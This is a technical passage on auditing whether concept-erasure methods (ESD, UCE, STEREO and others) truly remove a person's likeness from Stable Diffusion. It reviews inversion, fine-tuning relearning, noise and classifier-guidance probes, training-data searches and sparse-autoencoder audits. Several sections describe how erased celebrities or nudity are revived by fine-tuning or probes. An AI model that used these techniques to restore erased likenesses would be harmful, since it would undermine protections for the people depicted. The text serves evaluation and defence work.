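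**New scenes.** In tests of Concept Inversion, the researchers put learned words into prompts for new scenes, and the pictures fitted those prompts about as well as the original model's pictures did. A word that works in new scenes can't be a copy of one photo. But users have always trained textual inversion on their own pets and belongings to place them in new scenes, so a word can pass this test even if the model didn't know the subject beforehand. The researchers also found that a word learned on a model with Van Gogh's style erased reproduced the style in the unedited model. They took this as a sign that erasure had only moved the concept to a different embedding. That may be right, but the two models share most of their weights, so a word that describes the style from scratch would probably work in both.

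Latent inversion offers even less. In these experiments it returned the tester's input picture, with the same pose and background. Someone who wants to misuse P's likeness gains little from getting back a picture they already have, but a word that puts P in any scene is a serious problem.

The likelihood scores in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* and the penalty in TINA+ are both meant to rule out starting noise that has the picture hidden in it, but both measure only the length of the noise vector. Shuffling the vector's 16,384 numbers removes the picture without changing the length, so the picture must depend on the order of the numbers, which neither check measures. Neither can therefore distinguish a face the network learned from one encoded in the noise.

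The scrambled church picture from Memories of Forgotten Concepts is a partial check. Its seed scored 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact picture, and its reconstruction reached only 15 decibels. The measurements can therefore be used to distinguish a very strange picture from a normal one. But a portrait of a stranger is a normal picture, and nothing in the paper suggests it would score worse than a portrait of a celebrity.

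Xiang and colleagues also argue from the network's internal activity. The recovered noises for four erased objects looked alike, but the activity they caused in the network fell into four clear groups. One would also expect these groups if the noise supplied the information, since a network behaves differently when drawing a church than when drawing a fish.

**Unseen subjects.** The most direct reply is to run the test on something the model never saw. The Concept Inversion paper tried textual inversion on four film characters. A search of LAION-5B, a web collection like the one used to train Stable Diffusion, found many pictures of two of them and few or none of the other two, one of whom first appeared in a film released after the collection. Textual inversion worked visibly worse for the rarer pair. The researchers also trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving all zeros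 out of one model's training data, and inversion produced worse zeros with that model.

These are the right kind of experiment, and they show that a learned embedding can't make every model produce every image. However, the paper gives example pictures without success rates, and a new face is much easier for a model to produce than a new digit. A model trained without zeros hasn't learned the shape at all, whereas Stable Diffusion was trained on enormous numbers of faces, and a stranger's face differs from those only in its combination of features.

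In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, textual inversion succeeded in 71.2% of pictures after erasure with UCE and 6.3% after erasure with STEREO. The two figures would be about the same if the pictures alone determined the result, so the weights clearly matter. But this comparison can't separate knowledge of the erased thing from the general damage that STEREO does.

### The missing volunteers

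None of the published experiments covered here ran the same inversion on a real person who was absent from the model's training data, so the five celebrities have no matched control. We don't know whether a volunteer with 25 photos would have reached 20% or 60% in the Concept Inversion test. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether ESD's 60.7% reflects traces of the celebrities left in the model or just the photos used for the inversion.

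Such a control would be easy to add for textual inversion. The tester could use each learned word in prompts for new scenes and compare the results with photos the program never used. For latent inversion, the tester would have to use real photographs of everyone as targets instead of generated pictures, and the test might then reconstruct everyone too well to tell P from the volunteers.

A tester can also avoid the problem by using less of P. *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* looks for a distribution of noises that lead to a picture, whereas most methods look for a single noise. The broader the distribution, the less information about the picture any one noise has to contain, and the more must come from the model's weights.

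Lu and colleagues use a probe that needs no reference picture. It takes an ordinary prompt and adds a little extra random noise after each denoising step, so that the picture can depart from the result the edit steers it towards. They repeated this at several noise strengths and kept the picture that best matched the name of the erased thing. The classifier recognised the erased thing in 30.7% of pictures after ESD-x, up from 3.6% with the plain prompt, and in 21.9% after UCE, up from 4.4%. After STEREO it rose only from 0.0% to 1.1%. Some of the increase comes from keeping the best of several tries, and the probe has been tried only on objects and styles. When testing for P, the tester would have to give made-up names the same number of tries. Even so, a likeness obtained this way would be better evidence about the weights than a reconstructed photo.

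For the celebrities tested so far, the answer depends on the erasure method. After ESD, the weights almost certainly still encoded the faces of Swift, Musk and Lambert. The better evidence for this is that short prompts brought the faces back, since a few words can describe very little of a face. For UCE, the design of the edit and the planted triggers that survived it are stronger evidence than the learned words for Pitt and Jolie.

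It is unclear whether STEREO removed the three faces, because the only sign that they remain comes from noise calculated from pictures of them. With the same target pictures, Musk's rate fell from 98% after ESD to 46% after STEREO, so the edit had some effect. It may have removed part of the model's information about Musk or made the model worse at reproducing faces in general. Without results for strangers, the 46% doesn't show whether his face was still in the weights.

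## Fine-tuning the model to see whether the person returns

A tester who has an erased model's weights can also train the model a little further and check whether it can depict P again. Researchers call two experiments of this kind "relearning." In one, the tester trains the model on photos of P. In the other, the tester trains it on pictures of other people or of no people, then prompts it with P's name.

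The return of P's face after fine-tuning is direct evidence of suppression only if the training images don't include P. If the model can depict P again after training on pictures of ten other actors, its weights must already have held P's face, because those pictures can't have supplied it. After training on photos of P, the model may have learned the face from the photos.

### Training on photos of the person

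DreamBooth and LoRA are the usual tools for teaching a model a new face, and people often combine them. DreamBooth ties a rare word v to the person shown in a few photos. Textual inversion adjusts only a word's embedding, but DreamBooth changes the network's weights. For a person, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \text{“a photo of } v\text{”}) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z'_t, t, \text{“a photo of a person”}) \rVert^2$$

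The left-hand term uses photos of P (z_t). The right-hand term uses pictures of other people (z′_t) and keeps the model from giving everybody P's face. The constant λ sets their relative weight.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of weights that training adjusts. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. If W is 768 × 768, B might be 768 × 4 and A 4 × 768. Training then adjusts 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824, about 1% as many. The result is a small file that people can share separately from the model.

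Liu and Zhang used DreamBooth to test models from which ESD or UCE had erased one of ten objects, such as churches and parachutes, or one of five painters' styles. They did not test any people. They trained each model for 500 steps on examples of the erased object or style. They also tried reversing ESD's objective for about 200 steps, so that the erased name would again guide the model towards the concept. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the objects, averaged over all ten.

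| Stage | Erased with ESD | Erased with UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| After erasure | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| After DreamBooth | 47.0% | 58.3% |
| After reversed ESD | 76.7% | 48.8% |

These figures show that a short training run can undo the effect of an erasure, but they don't show where the returning objects came from. As with the chain saws, the training pictures probably contributed a good deal to the painters' styles. Pictures from the unedited model scored 0.226 for how well they matched a description of Caravaggio's style. The score fell to 0.099 after ESD and rose to 0.971 after DreamBooth.

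The reversed ESD objective needs no example pictures, but it does need a second network to supply the target for each training step. The paper is unclear about whether this network is the erased model or the unedited one. If it is the unedited one, training on its targets puts the concept back into the erased model, much as training on photos would.

Fine-tuning can also hide a concept. The recognition rate for golf balls was still 68.5% after erasure with UCE, but fine-tuning with DreamBooth reduced it to 15.0%. A tester who looked only at the final figure would have concluded that UCE had erased the concept fairly well.

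### Training on other people

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, ran the more informative experiment on real people. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the list and prompts from the standard celebrity test. They then trained the model for 1,000 steps on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities, including Amy Winehouse, Jimmy Carter and Kristen Stewart. In this training, they used LoRA for most of the erasure methods but adjusted all the weights for UCE. They then prompted the model with the erased people's names and counted how often the GIPHY detector recognised them.

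| Erasure method | Recognised after erasure | Recognised after training on other celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The most striking case is EraseDiff, which passed the name test perfectly. After fine-tuning on ten other people, the model drew the erased celebrities recognisably more than two-thirds of the time. SDD and SalUn had not erased the celebrities very well even before this fine-tuning. The same effect appeared on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where ESD's rate rose from 29.1% to 92.9%.

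Very little training can bring an erased person back. When the researchers used MACE to erase only ten celebrities, 20 fine-tuning steps brought back some of the likenesses. With ESD, the effect grew with the number of people erased, but it was already very strong with one person.

These training pictures also showed celebrities, so they were not wholly unrelated. That doesn't weaken the conclusion about the weights, because a picture of Jimmy Carter contains no information about Andrew Garfield's face. A more serious worry is that the unedited model may have generated the pictures. If so, they might reflect some of its general tendencies, and training on them might make the erased model more like the unedited one again.

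George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, avoided this by generating their training pictures with a different model, Stable Diffusion 3, and using a classifier to discard any that contained the erased concept. A test for P should use a face matcher to discard pictures of P, because a single overlooked one would spoil the result. The researchers trained each erased model on ten topics in turn, with 50 pictures for each. The table gives their recognition rates for three celebrities before and after this training.

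| Person | Unedited model | ESD | MACE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Pitt | 68% | 3% → 54% | 4% → 33% | 4% → 24% |
| Angelina Jolie | 92% | 8% → 52% | 28% → 32% | 34% → 36% |
| Lionel Messi | 71% | 8% → 55% | 28% → 38% | 24% → 36% |

ESD clearly fails for all three people. The evidence on MACE and UCE is mixed. Pitt's rate rose a lot, but Jolie's hardly changed and was already high before the extra training.

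George and colleagues' rule for declaring a revival is too lenient on erasure methods to support a claim that a model cannot depict a person. The classifier has to recognise the concept at least 30% of the time, and a score for how well the pictures match their prompts has to come within 0.02 of the unedited model's. After an erasure method called Selective Amnesia, the extra training raised Jolie's recognition rate from 34% to 61%, but this did not count as a revival because the prompt score was 0.30 and the rule required 0.32.

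### Why the face comes back, and why it sometimes doesn't

Erasure usually changes the weights only slightly, because the developer wants the model to still draw everything else. Suppose erasing P changes two weights from (5, 2) to (2, 2), and training on other faces then moves them to (3, 5). Most of that second movement is unrelated to P, but the first weight is now a third of the way back to its old value.

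In *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025), Yuan, Zhao and colleagues argue that many erasure methods make it easy for fine-tuning to bring back what was erased. They explain that the part of the training that protects other pictures holds the weights near their original values, while the part that erases never settles at a stable solution. Further ordinary training therefore tends to move the model back to its original solution. The researchers erased Van Gogh's style with the erasure method ESD, then trained the model on pictures in other styles. A classifier found his style in none of the model's pictures after the erasure, but in all of them after the further training.

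Suriyakumar and colleagues derived a formal result for a much simpler, linear model:

$$\lVert P_C\, \nabla L_t \rVert \ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

The left-hand side is the part of the training gradient that falls in the erased directions C. On the right, 1 − α_t is larger when the picture is noisier, and γ is the smallest overlap between C and any of the directions used in the new training. If even one of those directions has no overlap with C, γ is zero and the formula guarantees nothing. The formula therefore supports less than the researchers' conclusion that any overlap at all is enough to bring something back. The experiments on celebrities are better evidence than the theory.

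UCE was the exception in those experiments. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE's edit holds because it redirects the celebrity's name to something general, such as "a person", inside the cross-attention layers. Training on pictures of other celebrities is unlikely to undo that. But the triggers that Braun and colleagues planted still brought celebrities back in 82% of pictures after UCE. A model can therefore pass this test while its weights still hold the face, so passing is weak evidence that the face was removed.

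The choice of erasure method also does not reliably predict the result. After using UCE to erase golf balls, George and colleagues detected them in 1% of pictures, Liu and Zhang in 68.5%, and a later study in 80%. The studies used different classifiers and settings, and UCE seems sensitive to the settings. A developer who reports using a published method still has to test the resulting weights for P.

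Training can also make an erased thing reappear when the prompt asks for something else. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that some models drew an erased car when prompted for an aeroplane. They measured this only for objects, but it is a good reason to run the face matcher on pictures generated from other people's names as well as from P's.

### Relearning speed

Training on P's own photos becomes informative if the tester measures how fast the model learns. Relearning speed is the number of training steps the erased model needs before it draws P at a rate fixed in advance, for example a recognisable likeness in half of 100 pictures. The tester then trains another copy of the erased model on photos of a matched control, a comparable person whom the model never saw, and calculates the saving:

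$$S = 1 - \frac{n_P}{n_U}$$

Here n_P is the number of steps needed for P and n_U the number needed for the unseen person.

In a hypothetical example, the model can depict P again after 40 steps of fine-tuning but needs 400 to learn the unseen person. P therefore took 90% fewer steps (1 − 40/400 = 0.9). If both sets of photos were equally good, they can't explain the difference, and the weights almost certainly still held a lot of information about P before fine-tuning.

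Now suppose that both need 400 steps. The saving is zero, and the model has learned P's face from the photos just as it would learn anyone's. By step 400 the pictures of P may look equally convincing in both cases. A tester who looked only at those pictures would report that P had "returned", even though the model had retained nothing of P's face before fine-tuning.

A saving of zero in the edited model supports removal only if there was a saving for P in the unedited model, for example if P took only 40 steps there. If P takes 400 steps in the unedited model too, the edited model's result is not evidence that the edit removed P.

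P may also need more steps than the unseen person. If P needs 800 steps and the unseen person needs 400, the saving is −1, which suggests that the edited model still treats P's face differently from a stranger's.

The saving is a share of training steps and doesn't measure how much information about P the model retains. It can also change with the settings. At a higher learning rate, for example, the model might depict P after 10 steps and the stranger after 50, for a saving of 0.8. The tester should therefore fix the learning rate, the number of photos and the required rate of likeness beforehand. Here too, the tester needs more than one volunteer, because if strangers need between 250 and 600 steps, a result of 240 for P is only weak evidence that the model retains information about P.

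The captions used in fine-tuning can also affect the result. ESD trains a model to steer away from P's face when the prompt contains P's name. Fine-tuning on captions that contain that name has to reverse this effect first, which could make P seem harder to learn than a stranger. Using the same invented word in everyone's captions avoids this problem.

None of the celebrity experiments above included such a comparison. It wasn't necessary for showing that ESD only suppresses knowledge, because the training pictures showed other people. But when unrelated training has no effect on a model, as with one edited with UCE, relearning speed could still reveal remaining knowledge of the person.

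### Erasure built to resist relearning

Some newer methods try to make an erasure survive further training. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, simulate an attacker's fine-tuning while they erase. They adjust the weights so that relearning the erased concept is slow and damages the model's ability to draw related things. If the erased concept is nudity, these include ordinary pictures of women. After one step of fine-tuning on nudity, one protected model's picture for "woman" had no human features. Its pictures improved over the next 11 steps, but their quality stayed rather low.

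They tested the method on nudity, two cartoon characters and two painters' styles. For nudity, they combined it with a version of ESD that changes the whole network, then trained the protected and unprotected models on explicit pictures. The protection slowed relearning but didn't prevent it. After 50 steps, a detector found nudity in 2.1% of the protected model's pictures and 32.4% of the unprotected model's. After 200 steps, the figures were 38.0% and 60.6%.

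The protection worked better against harmless training. With UCE as the underlying method, 300 steps on clean pictures raised the rate from 1.4% to 4.2% with the protection and from 16.9% to 26.8% without it.

*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) adds a few minutes of further training to a model after the erasure. The method first records the network's activity for things that look like the erased one, such as pearls, marbles and eggs if the erased thing is a golf ball. It then continues the erasure but removes from each step any change in the directions that this activity occupies. The idea is that later training mostly changes the model in those directions and so leaves the erasure intact.

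They compared their method with meta-unlearning by training models on ten related topics in turn, after ESD had erased either golf balls or Van Gogh's style. The table shows the highest rate at which a classifier recognised the erased object or style during this training.

| Protection added to ESD | Golf ball | Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 71.4% |
| Projected gradient unlearning | 40.0% | 28.6% |
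| Meta-unlearning | 22.5% | 35.2% |

The researchers describe the result for Van Gogh as complete protection because they count only rates of 30% or more as a revival. But the rate was 28.6%, more than one picture in four, and the same rate for P would plainly disprove a claim that the model cannot draw P. For golf balls, their method only delayed the revival from the first training topic to the fourth.

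Yuan and colleagues train the model with the ordinary objective to draw something else under the erased thing's name, rather than pushing it away from that thing. This should leave the weights at a stable new solution, so that later training does not move them back toward the old one. They tested the method on small models that draw ten kinds of object from a label. After 20,000 steps of erasure and a long run of training on the other nine kinds, cars came back in at most 3.2% of pictures, but cats in 25.2%. Doubling the length of the erasure brought cats below 6%. A developer who erases P this way may need far more training than the 1,000 steps that ESD takes.

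How well a model resists relearning also depends on how the attacker trains it. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) develops unlearning methods meant to slow relearning under plain gradient descent, which few people use to train modern models. When the researchers used Adam, a common alternative, on Stable Diffusion, their methods were about as easy to reverse as older ones. A tester should therefore try more than one training method before accepting that an erasure resists relearning.

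We can't conclude from these results that such protection would work for P, because Gao, Aladawi, Yuan and their colleagues tested no real people, and faces may be harder. Protecting P by damaging related knowledge could ruin the model's pictures of everybody else once a user starts training it on pictures of P. The projection method would presumably need people who look like P in place of pearls and eggs, and nobody knows how many.

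Resisting relearning also conflicts with removal. A model that learns strangers in 400 steps but needs 4,000 for P protects P better than a model retrained without P's pictures would. However, its weights must contain something that singles P out. A developer can reasonably aim for either resistance or removal, but should say which one it claims.

### Weights that anyone can download

Passing both experiments supports a claim only about what the weights hold. Anyone with a few photos of P can still teach a capable model the face. In the invented example where P and the stranger both need 400 steps, the developer has a good result, but a user can still produce P's likeness after those 400 steps. Once somebody has trained and shared a LoRA file of P, other users can download it and skip the training.

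The experiments with harmless training show that P may also come back without anybody intending it. A company could download a model from which P has been erased, train it on portraits of other people and publish the result, unaware that P's name produces P's likeness again. Before publishing weights, a developer should train copies of the model on several kinds of picture that users are likely to choose, then prompt each copy with P's name.

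A developer that keeps its weights private can stop users from training them, but its own updates may restore the model's ability to depict P. A test result applies only to the weights tested, so the developer has to repeat the test after every update.

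## Evidence from training records and from inside the network

A developer may say that its model can't draw P because it never trained on pictures of P. A tester can check whether it did by searching the training data, without generating any images. If the data did include P and the developer has since erased P from the model, a tester with the weights can examine how the edit changed the network's internal activity.

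### Searching the training data

In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) searched LAION's web collections for 400 celebrities and 400 politicians. They used an index to find every caption containing a person's name, then used a face matcher to compare up to 100,000 of the captioned pictures with up to ten reference photos of that person.

The matcher is necessary because a caption can name somebody who isn't in the picture. Some pictures whose captions name Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, don't show her. Across all the people and artists in the study, only about 60% of the pictures whose captions named them showed the person or the artist's style.

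LAION lists the web addresses of pictures, and the researchers could still download only 74% of the pictures they wanted. Suppose P's name appears in 2,000 captions and 1,200 of those pictures show P. An outside tester who can download 74% of the pictures will find about 888 that show P, while a developer that kept its training pictures can count all 1,200.

Searching the training data for one spelling of a person's name can miss nearly all of their pictures. In an earlier version of the study, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) found only 172 pictures under the name of the actress Thandiwe Newton in an English-language collection of 2.3 billion. Yet Stable Diffusion 1.1 drew her much better than other celebrities with similar counts. The collection held another 12,177 pictures under the spelling "Thandie Newton", and the text encoder gave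 the two spellings almost the same embedding.

A tester has to search by face to find photos whose captions don't name P. Verma and colleagues tried this for ten very well-known celebrities on 100,000 random pictures, about 57,000 of which contained faces. They concluded that captions of photos showing a celebrity mostly name that celebrity. Captions are much less likely to name a private person, who may appear in a cousin's album under the caption "Summer 2014".

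A face search of the whole collection would also produce many false matches. If 57% of the 2.3 billion pictures contain a face, the matcher has to check about 1.3 billion pictures. At a false match rate of 1 in a million, one reference photo of P would give about 1,300 false matches, and people would have to separate these from the dozen pictures that do show P.

Information about P can also come from outside the main collection. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP, a text encoder that OpenAI trained separately. CLIP doesn't produce images, but if its training linked P's name with a bald man in a naval uniform, it can pass that link on to the image network. The resulting image might look somewhat like P even though the image network never trained on pictures of P.

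The records also have to cover any training after the main run, since a few photos are enough to teach a model a face at that stage. If the developer trained on pictures generated by another model, some of those may show P too. The developer also has to show that these are the training records for the weights it released. Outsiders can seldom check this, because few developers publish their training data.

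Training only on licensed pictures doesn't prove that a model cannot depict P. CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences and still generated Mickey Mouse, and a licensed photo library may well include press photos of P. If a developer says that the training data kept its model from learning any public figure's likeness, a tester can at least compare pictures generated from a few hundred famous names with pictures generated from made-up ones.

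### How many pictures a model needs

If the search finds 30 pictures of P, the developer may reply that 30 are too few for the model to learn P's face. Verma and colleagues estimated how many are enough, a number they call the imitation threshold:

$$\text{threshold}(P) = \min\{k : \text{a model trained on } k \text{ pictures of } P \text{ draws a recognisable } P\}$$

Measuring this directly for one person would require training a series of models that differ only in how many pictures of that person are in their training data. The researchers estimate that doing so for someone with 100,000 pictures would cost about $10 million.

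They compared different people within the same model instead. They generated 1,000 close-ups of each person and used a face matcher to score how closely these resembled that person's training pictures. They then sorted the people by number of training pictures and used a standard statistical method to find where the average score jumps.

| Model | Training data | Threshold, celebrities | Threshold, politicians |
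|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | LAION-400M | 626 | 449 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION2B-en | 399 | 284 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION2B-en | 371 | 302 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B | 617 | 385 |

The paper gives standard errors of 1 to 5 pictures, but these apply to an average over 1,000 random subsets of the people. For celebrities on Stable Diffusion 1.1, the paper's graph shows 399 ± 85 pictures, where the 85 is apparently the spread between subsets. The researchers also trained models on different numbers of pictures of things the models had not seen before, and found thresholds within 10% of their estimates.

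In the 2024 version, Verma and colleagues concluded that models cannot imitate anything that appears fewer than 200 times in their training data. This is too strong to rely on for P. The method estimates one threshold for a whole group, such as celebrities, and according to the 2025 paper, it can't give one for an individual member. In the 2024 version, Verma and colleagues also asked 15 people to rate pictures of 40 celebrities. The raters' judgements agreed with the estimated threshold 82.5% of the time, which would put seven of the 40 celebrities on the wrong side of it.

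The threshold also marks a jump in the average score over 1,000 pictures. A model that trained on 50 pictures of P might have a low average but still produce a good likeness now and then.

A model may also draw P poorly even when the count is high. The search found 706 pictures of Cacee Cobb, but she was alone in only six of them, and Stable Diffusion 1.1 drew her poorly. The researchers suspect that a model has trouble linking a name to one face among several. This may also explain why politicians have lower thresholds, since politicians with fewer than 1,000 pictures were alone in about twice as many of them as comparable celebrities were.

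All four models in the table date from 2022 or earlier, and their thresholds don't simply rise or fall with the size of the collection. The 2024 paper attributes the difference between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 to their text encoders. A developer therefore can't apply the figure of 399 to a current model with a different text encoder and different captions.

Such a search can also find matched controls. In the 2025 study, the count was zero for several celebrities, including the actors Gabriel LaBelle and Dominic Sessa, who became famous after LAION collected its pictures. Many professional photos of them now exist, so they are better controls for a film star than a volunteer with phone snapshots. The tester would still have to check for other spellings and unnamed photos.

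### Two ways an erasure can work

If the model did train on P's pictures, the tester needs to know what the erasure changed. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu and colleagues propose that an edit can either interfere with the way a prompt guides the model or make the erased thing less likely whatever the prompt is. The difference is easiest to see if we split the probability of a picture x, given P's name c, into two factors:

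$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\; p(c \mid x)$$

Here p(x) is the probability that the model produces the picture without a prompt, and p(c|x) measures how well the picture fits the name. Guidance-based avoidance changes the effect of the name but leaves p(x) mostly unchanged, while destruction-based removal lowers p(x) for pictures of P.

Suppose one in a million pictures generated without a prompt shows P, and prompting with P's name makes this 100,000 times as likely, so that one picture in ten shows P. An avoidance edit might cancel the name's effect, so that only one picture in a million shows P even with the name. But a learned embedding or some other input could still make P 100,000 times as likely. A destructive edit might instead reduce the rate without a prompt to one in 10 billion. Then even an input as effective as the original name would produce P in only one picture in 100,000.

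Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls, and three artistic styles. They didn't test any people. Besides searching for prompts and embeddings, they used these probes:

- **Masked picture.** The tester covers the middle of a picture of the erased thing, and the edited model fills it in.
- **Half-finished picture.** The original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model does the rest.
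- **Extra noise.** The tester uses an ordinary prompt but adds more random noise than usual after each step.
- **Classifier guidance.** A small classifier estimates whether a partly denoised latent contains the erased thing, and the program keeps adjusting the latent to raise that estimate.

The adjustment in classifier guidance is

$$z_t \leftarrow z_t - s\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t}\,\ell(f(z_t,t))$$

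where f is the classifier's estimate, ℓ is its error if the right answer is "yes", σ_t is the noise level, and s is the strength of the guidance.

The table shows how often a separate classifier recognised the erased concept in the finished images. The figures for classifier guidance come from an online summary of the study by Lu and colleagues. Task Vector erases a concept by moving the model's weights away from where further training on that concept would take them.

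| Erasure method | Textual inversion | Masked picture | Half-finished picture (5 steps) | Extra noise | Classifier guidance | Classifier guidance and extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 69.1% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 69.1% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 47.8% | 73.3% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 68.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Task Vector | 6.2% | 66.8% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.2% | 35.1% |
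| STEREO | 6.3% | 63.8% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 61.7% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 4.1% |

UCE and ESD-x do badly on every probe, which is consistent with avoidance. Gradient ascent resists the probes best, but it did the most damage to unrelated pictures. For the methods in between, the result depends heavily on the probe. Task Vector resists textual inversion well but classifier guidance much less well. After RECE, the prompt search UnlearnDiffAtk recovered the erased concept in only 7.2% of pictures, but the edited model completed 36.5% of the half-finished pictures. STEREO resists extra noise and classifier guidance separately, but the two together recover the erased concept in a fifth of the pictures.

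Apart from the masked pictures, textual inversion was the strongest single probe for UCE, ESD-x and RECE, though not for every object. Extra noise made models generate churches again after UCE and both versions of ESD had erased them, in cases where textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed.

The masked pictures are weaker evidence. The rates are between 61.7% and 69.1% for methods that differ greatly on the other probes, so the classifier is probably responding mostly to the part of the picture left visible. If only the middle of a church is missing, it may recognise the church from its edges. When testing for P, the tester should cover the whole face in photos of P and of a control person, then check whether the model restores P's face more often than the control's.

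Having the edited model finish a partly denoised image from the original model may be a better test for people than for churches. Identity forms late in denoising, so the original model's first few steps reveal little about P's face. If the edited model completes the outline as P, the details probably came from its own weights. The tester can make a comparable starting point for a control person by adding noise to a photo of them.

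Classifier guidance is harder to interpret, because the tester trains the classifier on pictures of P and the classifier then pushes the latent towards P at every step. A strong enough push might produce P's face from any model that generates faces well. Running the same test on people who were not in the model's training data would show how much of the result comes from the classifier.

The mathematical argument for the noise probe assumes that the edited model still has some weak signal of the erased thing, so it can't prove that the signal exists.

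Ordinary amounts of noise can produce much of the effect. The plain tests used a sampler that adds no randomness after the start. A standard sampler that adds fresh noise at every step raised the recognition rate to 20.4% after ESD-x and 16.9% after UCE. A test report should therefore name the sampler, and testers should try several.

The researchers also generated pictures from the erased name at successive stages of the erasure. The pictures changed abruptly and became quite varied with avoidance methods, while with destructive methods the erased thing deteriorated gradually and tended to turn into a single, similar thing. They concluded that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

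### Looking for the person in the network's features

While a network denoises a picture, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every region of the picture. A single activation can respond to several unrelated things, so reading activations one at a time gives little evidence about whether P's face is involved.

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. Leaving out some scaling, it computes

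$$z = \text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

The list of activations is h, and z gives the strength of each feature. TopK sets all but the K strongest features to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h. For 1,280 activations, for example, there might be 5,120 features, with at most 32 active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something people can recognise, such as fur or a wheel.

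Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used these features to audit Stable Diffusion 1.4 after erasure with six methods. They tested four kinds of object, four painters' styles, nudity, and four characters and logos, including Pikachu and Spider-Man. They tested no real people.

For cats, they wrote pairs of prompts describing the same scene, one with a cat and one with a dog. They kept the cases in which the original model drew the cat and the edited model didn't. Then they picked the three places in the network where the original model responded most to the change of animal, and trained a sparse autoencoder at each, using only that model's activations.

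Next they looked for features that responded strongly to "cat" in the original model but weakly in the edited one. Each feature's score was

$$V = A\,(1 - R)$$

where A is its average response in the original model divided by the variation in that response, and R is the share of the response that survives in the edited model. If a feature's average response is 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, then A = 4. If the response falls to 0.2 after erasure, R = 0.1 and V = 3.6. A feature that responds just as strongly as before scores zero.

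They selected the ten highest-scoring features at each place, 30 in all. While the edited model generated new pictures, they added the original model's average response on those features to the edited model's activations, in every region and at every step. As a control, they applied the same values to randomly chosen features.

The table shows how often a detector recognised the erased thing. With random features, the rate was never above 8% in these cases.

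| Erased thing | After ESD-x | After ESD-u | After UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74% | 10% | 76% |
| Truck | 96% | 79% | 62% |
| Van Gogh's style | 12% | 0% | 15% |
| Seurat's style | 94% | 55% | 78% |
| Pikachu | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| Spider-Man | 24% | 4% | 55% |
| Nudity | 71% | 48% | 59% |

Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if it scored at least 20 percentage points above the random control and passed a statistical test. By that rule, they recovered objects and nudity in 26 of 28 combinations of concept and erasure method, but styles, characters and logos in only 14 of 39.

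These figures are probably too high, because the researchers tried two ways of choosing where to intervene, reported the better result for each case, and had already looked at some of the test scenes. They call the comparison exploratory. When they fixed the procedure beforehand and generated new pictures of cats after UCE, the detector recognised a cat in only 7 of 48, and in none for the random control. On a version of FLUX from which they had erased a breed of dog, the result was 11 of 48, barely more than the control's 8.

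The detector also accepted some pictures that had cat fur but no cat. Three people judged that 10 of 20 sampled cat pictures showed both the cat and the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for the random control.

### Does a trace mean that the model can draw P?

A tester could train a classifier to tell from the network's activations whether a prompt contained P's name, but even 99% accuracy would not show whether the network had learned P's face. The classifier would probably do just as well on a model trained without any data about P, because different names produce different embeddings and therefore different activations.

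Changing the activations and looking at the pictures is a better test, because it shows that the trace has an effect. But Shi and colleagues added values taken from the original model, and these could make the edited model draw the erased thing even when the prompt didn't mention it. The edited model may have kept its knowledge of cats, or may have put together a cat from the information in those values. They say their audit can't determine how much knowledge remained.

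The added values are the same in every region of the picture, so they can't specify where P's nose or eyes go. They could still describe P as words would, with one feature for a square jaw and another for grey hair. But if they produced sharp likenesses of P in many scenes, I would be wrong to dismiss them as a description, because 30 general features are unlikely to specify one person so exactly.

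### Does finding no trace mean that nothing is there?

The audit's results show how easily an inspection can miss something. After ESD-u, Shi and colleagues recovered bicycles, trucks, Seurat's style, Stormtroopers and nudity with one way of choosing the three places, but nothing with the other. A tester who had tried only the unsuccessful method would have reported no trace of them.

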